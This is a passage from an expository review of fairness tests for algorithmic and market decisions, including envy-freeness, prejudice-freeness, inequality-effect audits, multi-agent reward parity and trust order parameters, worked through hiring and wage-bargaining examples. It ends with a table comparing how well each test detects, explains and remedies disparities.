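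In the training example, everyone in group b envies group a. Someone in group b with a training cost of 0.3 gains nothing, but in group a the same person would train and expect a gain of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42. Someone with a cost of 0.7 would not train in either group, but in group a they would still have a 20% chance of the job, worth 0.16.

When the decision is yes or no, only two features of the rule matter to an applicant, the chance of getting the job with training (the true positive rate) and the chance without it (the false positive rate). If both rates are the same in the two groups, nobody would gain by switching groups. If either rate is lower in group b, the members of b who made the corresponding choice about training would rather be in group a. Patty and Penn therefore state in Theorem 1 that the rule is envy-free exactly when the error rates are equal, assuming that preferences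 do not depend on group and that some people in each group make each choice. In such cases, envy-freeness adds nothing to equal error rates.

With three or more possible decisions, envy-freeness is weaker than equalized odds, because equalized odds still guarantees envy-freeness but the reverse no longer holds. Suppose a firm pays every qualified person in group a 1.5, and tosses a coin to pay each qualified person in group b either 1.2 or 1.8. If people care only about their average pay, nobody envies anyone, although the firm violates equalized odds for wages. So as long as preferences are independent of group, envy-freeness can allow differences that violate equalized odds, but testing for it cannot reveal any differences that equalized odds misses.

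The envy test becomes more useful when a decision is worth less to one group. The firm that hires everyone who passes but pays group b half the premium, 0.4 instead of 0.8, has equal error rates in hiring. But someone in group b with a training cost of 0.3 will not train and can expect 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, while someone in group a with the same cost can expect 0.42. An auditor checking for envy would have to find out what the job was worth to each group, and so would discover the difference in pay. An auditor who tested wages for equalized odds would also discover it.

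The test misses differences in type between groups. If training costs range from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 2 in group b, a firm that hires everyone who passes is envy-free, because each person would keep the same cost after switching groups. But people who didn't yet know their cost would prefer group a. Their expected payoff would be about 0.34 in group a and 0.26 in group b, counting the 5% of each group who are qualified at no cost. Patty and Penn mention a version of the test that compares groups before people know their types. They liken it to John Rawls's original position, where people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They set this version aside because it is often impossible to satisfy when the groups have different distributions of types.

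Measuring envy also doesn't identify what keeps a disparity in place. The model assumes that one person's payoff does not depend on what others choose, so it compares one person's prospects under a fixed rule. Everyone in group b may wish to be in group a, but that isn't evidence of what would happen if firms changed their rule. There is also no envy when every candidate gets the same low offer.

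### Prejudice-freeness

Patty and Penn's other test comes after the decision. A rule is prejudice-free if nobody would rather have received the same decision as a member of the other group. They have in mind what happens next, when a lender, judge or later employer sees the decision and draws conclusions from it. For a yes-or-no problem, they represent the value of a decision as

probability of being qualified, given the decision and the group × w

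where w is how much it is worth to have others think one is qualified. They prove that prejudice-freeness is equivalent to predictive parity if and only if w is the same for both groups. Predictive parity here covers rejections as well as hires.

The firm with 200 applicants is envy-free but not prejudice-free, because its hires from group b are less often qualified than its hires from group a. Among the people it rejected, 20% from group a are qualified, compared with 10% from group b. A later employer who knows this will consider someone from group b less likely to be qualified, whether the firm hired or rejected them. As with the statistical metrics, a rule can generally be both envy-free and prejudice-free only if it makes no mistakes or the groups have equal base rates.

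The two tests can disagree about which group has a complaint. Under Coate and Loury's quota, the firm hired all the qualified people in both groups, along with three-quarters of the unqualified people in group b. Most people in group a would prefer to be in group b, where they could skip training and still have a 75% chance of the job, while nobody in group b would prefer to be in group a. By the envy test, then, the firm treats group a unfairly. After hiring, group b has the complaint. Every hire from group a is qualified, but only 30% of those from group b are, so being hired does little for the reputation of a qualified person from group b. An auditor who used both tests would find both the favourable treatment of group b and the low expectations of it that the quota preserved.

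Like sufficiency, prejudice-freeness fails to detect a wage gap when everyone is qualified. Patty and Penn present both tests only in theory and do not apply them to data.

### An algorithm's effect on inequality

Kasy describes a company that promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination because the algorithm is maximizing profit as intended.

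Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, identify three limitations of the usual fairness metrics. Under these metrics, inequality is acceptable if "merit" explains it, where merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's goal. The metrics also cover only treatment within the algorithm, and they compare groups without measuring inequality inside each group. Kasy and Abebe instead examine how an algorithm changes inequality in the whole population.

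To answer, an auditor first chooses a measure ν of the distribution of outcomes, such as the variance of incomes or the gap between two groups' averages. The effect of a small change in the algorithm is then

change in ν = average of (change in a person's chance of a favourable decision × effect of that decision on ν)

Suppose ν is the average square root of income, which gives more weight to people who have less. A job that raises one applicant's income from 20 to 30 would add 1.01 to the square root of that income, while a job that raises another's from 50 to 60 would add 0.67. Moving some of the chance of being hired from the richer applicant to the poorer one therefore raises ν, even if both belong to the same group or the richer applicant would be slightly more profitable to hire. Kasy and Abebe derive similar formulas for the firm's profit and for predictive parity, and show that the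 three can conflict.

Kasy explains that this requires data on the features the algorithm used, its decisions, and how people fared afterwards. Because the algorithm uses no other information, the analyst can compare people who had the same features but received different decisions. This works only if each decision was given to some people with those features. If a firm never hires anyone from group b, for example, its data provide no evidence of how a job would affect members of that group.

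Kasy also assumes, for simplicity, that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else. This assumption can make the method give the wrong answer in a bargaining market. In Kamp and Fish's model, group b's low pay limits what group a can get, and an estimate that held everyone else's pay fixed would leave out this effect.

Still, this approach is closer to practice than the definitions above. Kasy and Abebe include an empirical application and a step-by-step guide for auditors. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) builds on their work and considers a decision-maker whose goal is to reduce inequality, so its objective does not conflict with the measure.

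### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximizes, which depends on who owns and controls the data and the software. They propose to measure this power by working out what weights on different people's welfare would justify the decisions made.

The wage model can illustrate the idea. Imagine a planner who chooses the wage that maximizes

k × √(candidate's gain) + √(firm's gain)

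A planner who chose 1.5 would care equally about candidates and the firm (k = 1), while one who chose 1.1 would care a third as much about candidates as about the firm (k = 1/3). A firm that pays group a 1.5 and group b 1.1 therefore acts as if a gain for group b mattered a third as much as the same gain for group a. This method also works when every candidate gets 1.1, because it compares candidates with the firm.

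In the bargaining models, though, no planner chose those weights. Each firm maximizes its own profit, given what the others do, and a firm that paid group b more would not change the market. The weights measure how unequal the result is, but an auditor would not find the cause by asking who chose the objective.

The question is more useful when one organization chose the target, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" for such cases. Auditors would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing procedures, such as procurement reviews and impact assessments, and require evidence that people can correct wrong data and reach a human decision-maker. Because the test is a list of questions rather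 than a measurement, two auditors could easily reach different conclusions.

### Comparing expected rewards

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, such as programs, robots or people, that act in a shared environment. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts three fairness metrics to such systems by comparing rewards instead of decisions. An agent's expected reward is the average reward it would collect across all possible courses of events, weighted by their probability.

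Their version of demographic parity requires that two agents who differ only in a protected attribute have the same expected reward. It is closer to a paired-application test than to ordinary demographic parity, which compares whole groups. Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison only between agents who share a legitimate characteristic. Counterfactual fairness requires each agent's expected reward to stay the same when the analyst reverses the attribute for every agent at once.

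In the paper's example, people drive some of a city's cars and AI drives the rest. All the cars share the same roads, but the AI cars plan better routes and coordinate with one another. If being human-driven is a protected attribute, longer journeys for human drivers violate demographic parity, and the city might respond by giving human drivers their own lanes.

In Kamp and Fish's market, candidates from group a expect 0.689 of the surplus and those from group b expect 0.087. They differ only in group and strategy, and strategy is not an attribute in these definitions, so the market fails demographic parity. The counterfactual test is harder to interpret because it keeps every agent's strategy fixed. Suppose a candidate's label changes from b to a, and firms go by the new label while the candidate bargains as before. The candidate now gets 0.639 when the firm makes the first offer, but still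 asks for only 0.137 when going first. The average is 0.388, about halfway between the two groups. Asking for more would not have helped candidates while firms treated them as members of group b, but an auditor might conclude from this average that their own modest demands caused half the gap.

The definitions also come with measures of how badly a system fails them, and these can mislead. La Malfa and colleagues add up the signed differences in reward. If one agent receives 0.3 more reward than its counterpart and another receives 0.3 less, the total is zero, although both pairs violate the definition.

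To calculate expected rewards, an auditor needs a model of the whole system, including every agent's strategy. That is realistic for software agents in a simulation but much less so for a labour market. The paper gives only definitions and leaves experiments to future work. Its long-term aim is to search for rules of the environment that make the outcome fairer, which could produce a lasting remedy. In the bargaining example, one rule to test might be that people can leave only after they themselves have refused an offer. Both groups would then get about half the surplus. This rule would be hard to impose on real employers, but the designer of an automated marketplace could build it in.

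### Order parameters

Physicists describe a large collection of particles with order parameters, numbers that show what state the whole collection is in. Caticha and colleagues do the same for their simulated population, whose agents exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Their measure of discrimination is

R = average over all pairs of agents of (mutual trust × G)

Trust ranges from −1 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust). G is 1 if the two agents have the same label and −1 if they don't. R is therefore 1 when agents completely trust their own group and completely distrust the other. R is close to zero in a population of 100 that splits into two camps unrelated to the labels. Two similar averages measure whether opinions follow labels and whether agents trust those who agree with them.

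Together, the three numbers distinguish four states: polarization without discrimination, discrimination with opinions divided along group lines, discrimination without such a division, and a state in which members of the same group tend to distrust each other and no consistent camps form. The fourth state appears when enough agents favour the other group.

The state a population reaches depends on how many agents are biased and how strong their bias is. More time does not necessarily change that state. In one set of runs, Caticha and colleagues extended the simulation from 500 to a million interactions per ordered pair of agents, and the match between opinions and labels rose only from 0.033 to 0.034.

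The measure R can mislead when groups differ in size. Suppose 90 agents have label A, 10 have label B, and everybody trusts everybody completely. Most pairs then share a label, so R is 0.64 without any discrimination. Comparing trust within groups to trust between them would avoid this. Conversely, Caticha and colleagues warn that an R of zero does not prove that trust and group are unrelated.

A similar measure could detect segregation in hiring, as in the market that satisfied demographic parity overall even though every employer hired only from its own group. An auditor would score each pair of employer and applicant as 1 if the employer was willing to hire the applicant and −1 if not, then multiply the score by G. In that market, the average would be 1. The measure would not work in the wage models, because firms there belong to neither group.

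Caticha and colleagues suggest changing who interacts with whom, what agents remember, or which agents are in the population. They have not yet tested these remedies, or looked for the four states in populations of language models or people.

### Detection, cause and remedy

| Diagnostic | Does it detect a disparity between groups? | Does it identify the cause? | Does it point to a lasting remedy? |
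|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant unfairness | Only if someone ends up at or below zero | No | It shows that a better equilibrium exists, but not how to reach it |
| Envy-freeness | Yes, if the auditor knows what decisions are worth | No | No |
| Prejudice-freeness | Only if the same decision says different things about each group | No | No |
| Effect on inequality | Yes, and also gaps within groups | Only the algorithm's own contribution | Only if other people's behaviour stays the same |
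| Expected rewards | Yes | Partly, if the auditor can change the rules in a simulation | Yes, if agents in the simulation can adapt to the new rules |
| Order parameters | Yes for trust, no for wages | Partly, by varying the bias in a simulation | Possible remedies, but no tests of them |

None of these detects a wage gap much better than an ordinary metric with good wage data. They do better in the other two columns, or when everyone gets the same low wage. Blatant unfairness covers such cases if the wage is low enough, and a measure of inequality covers them if it includes the firms' owners.

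The market-level tests in particular are hard to apply in practice, because auditors rarely know what people believe and can't observe an equilibrium that has never occurred. Surveys like the one by Jäger and colleagues can reveal some of what workers believe. Firms' beliefs would be harder to discover, since a firm that knew it was underpaying people would have little reason to say so.

The second problem is worse, because an auditor has to derive the alternative equilibrium from a model, and models of wage bargaining allow a very wide range of equilibria. An employer could reasonably reply that finding a better equilibrium in a model does not show that the employer could have brought it about. Comparing the market with a similar one where the groups earn the same would provide better evidence, although the two markets might differ in other ways.

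To find the cause, an auditor would probably have to intervene. They could tell a random sample of underpaid candidates what other firms pay, as Jäger and colleagues did with some of the workers in their online experiment, and then track the candidates' wages. If candidates who refused 1.1 soon found jobs at 1.5, false beliefs were holding their pay down, and publishing wages should help for as long as people read them. If they ended up with 1.1 again, other firms really were making low offers, which would fit either the threats in Kamp and Fish's model or a prejudice that all employers share. In both cases, better information would not be enough, and a remedy would have to change the behavior of many firms at once.
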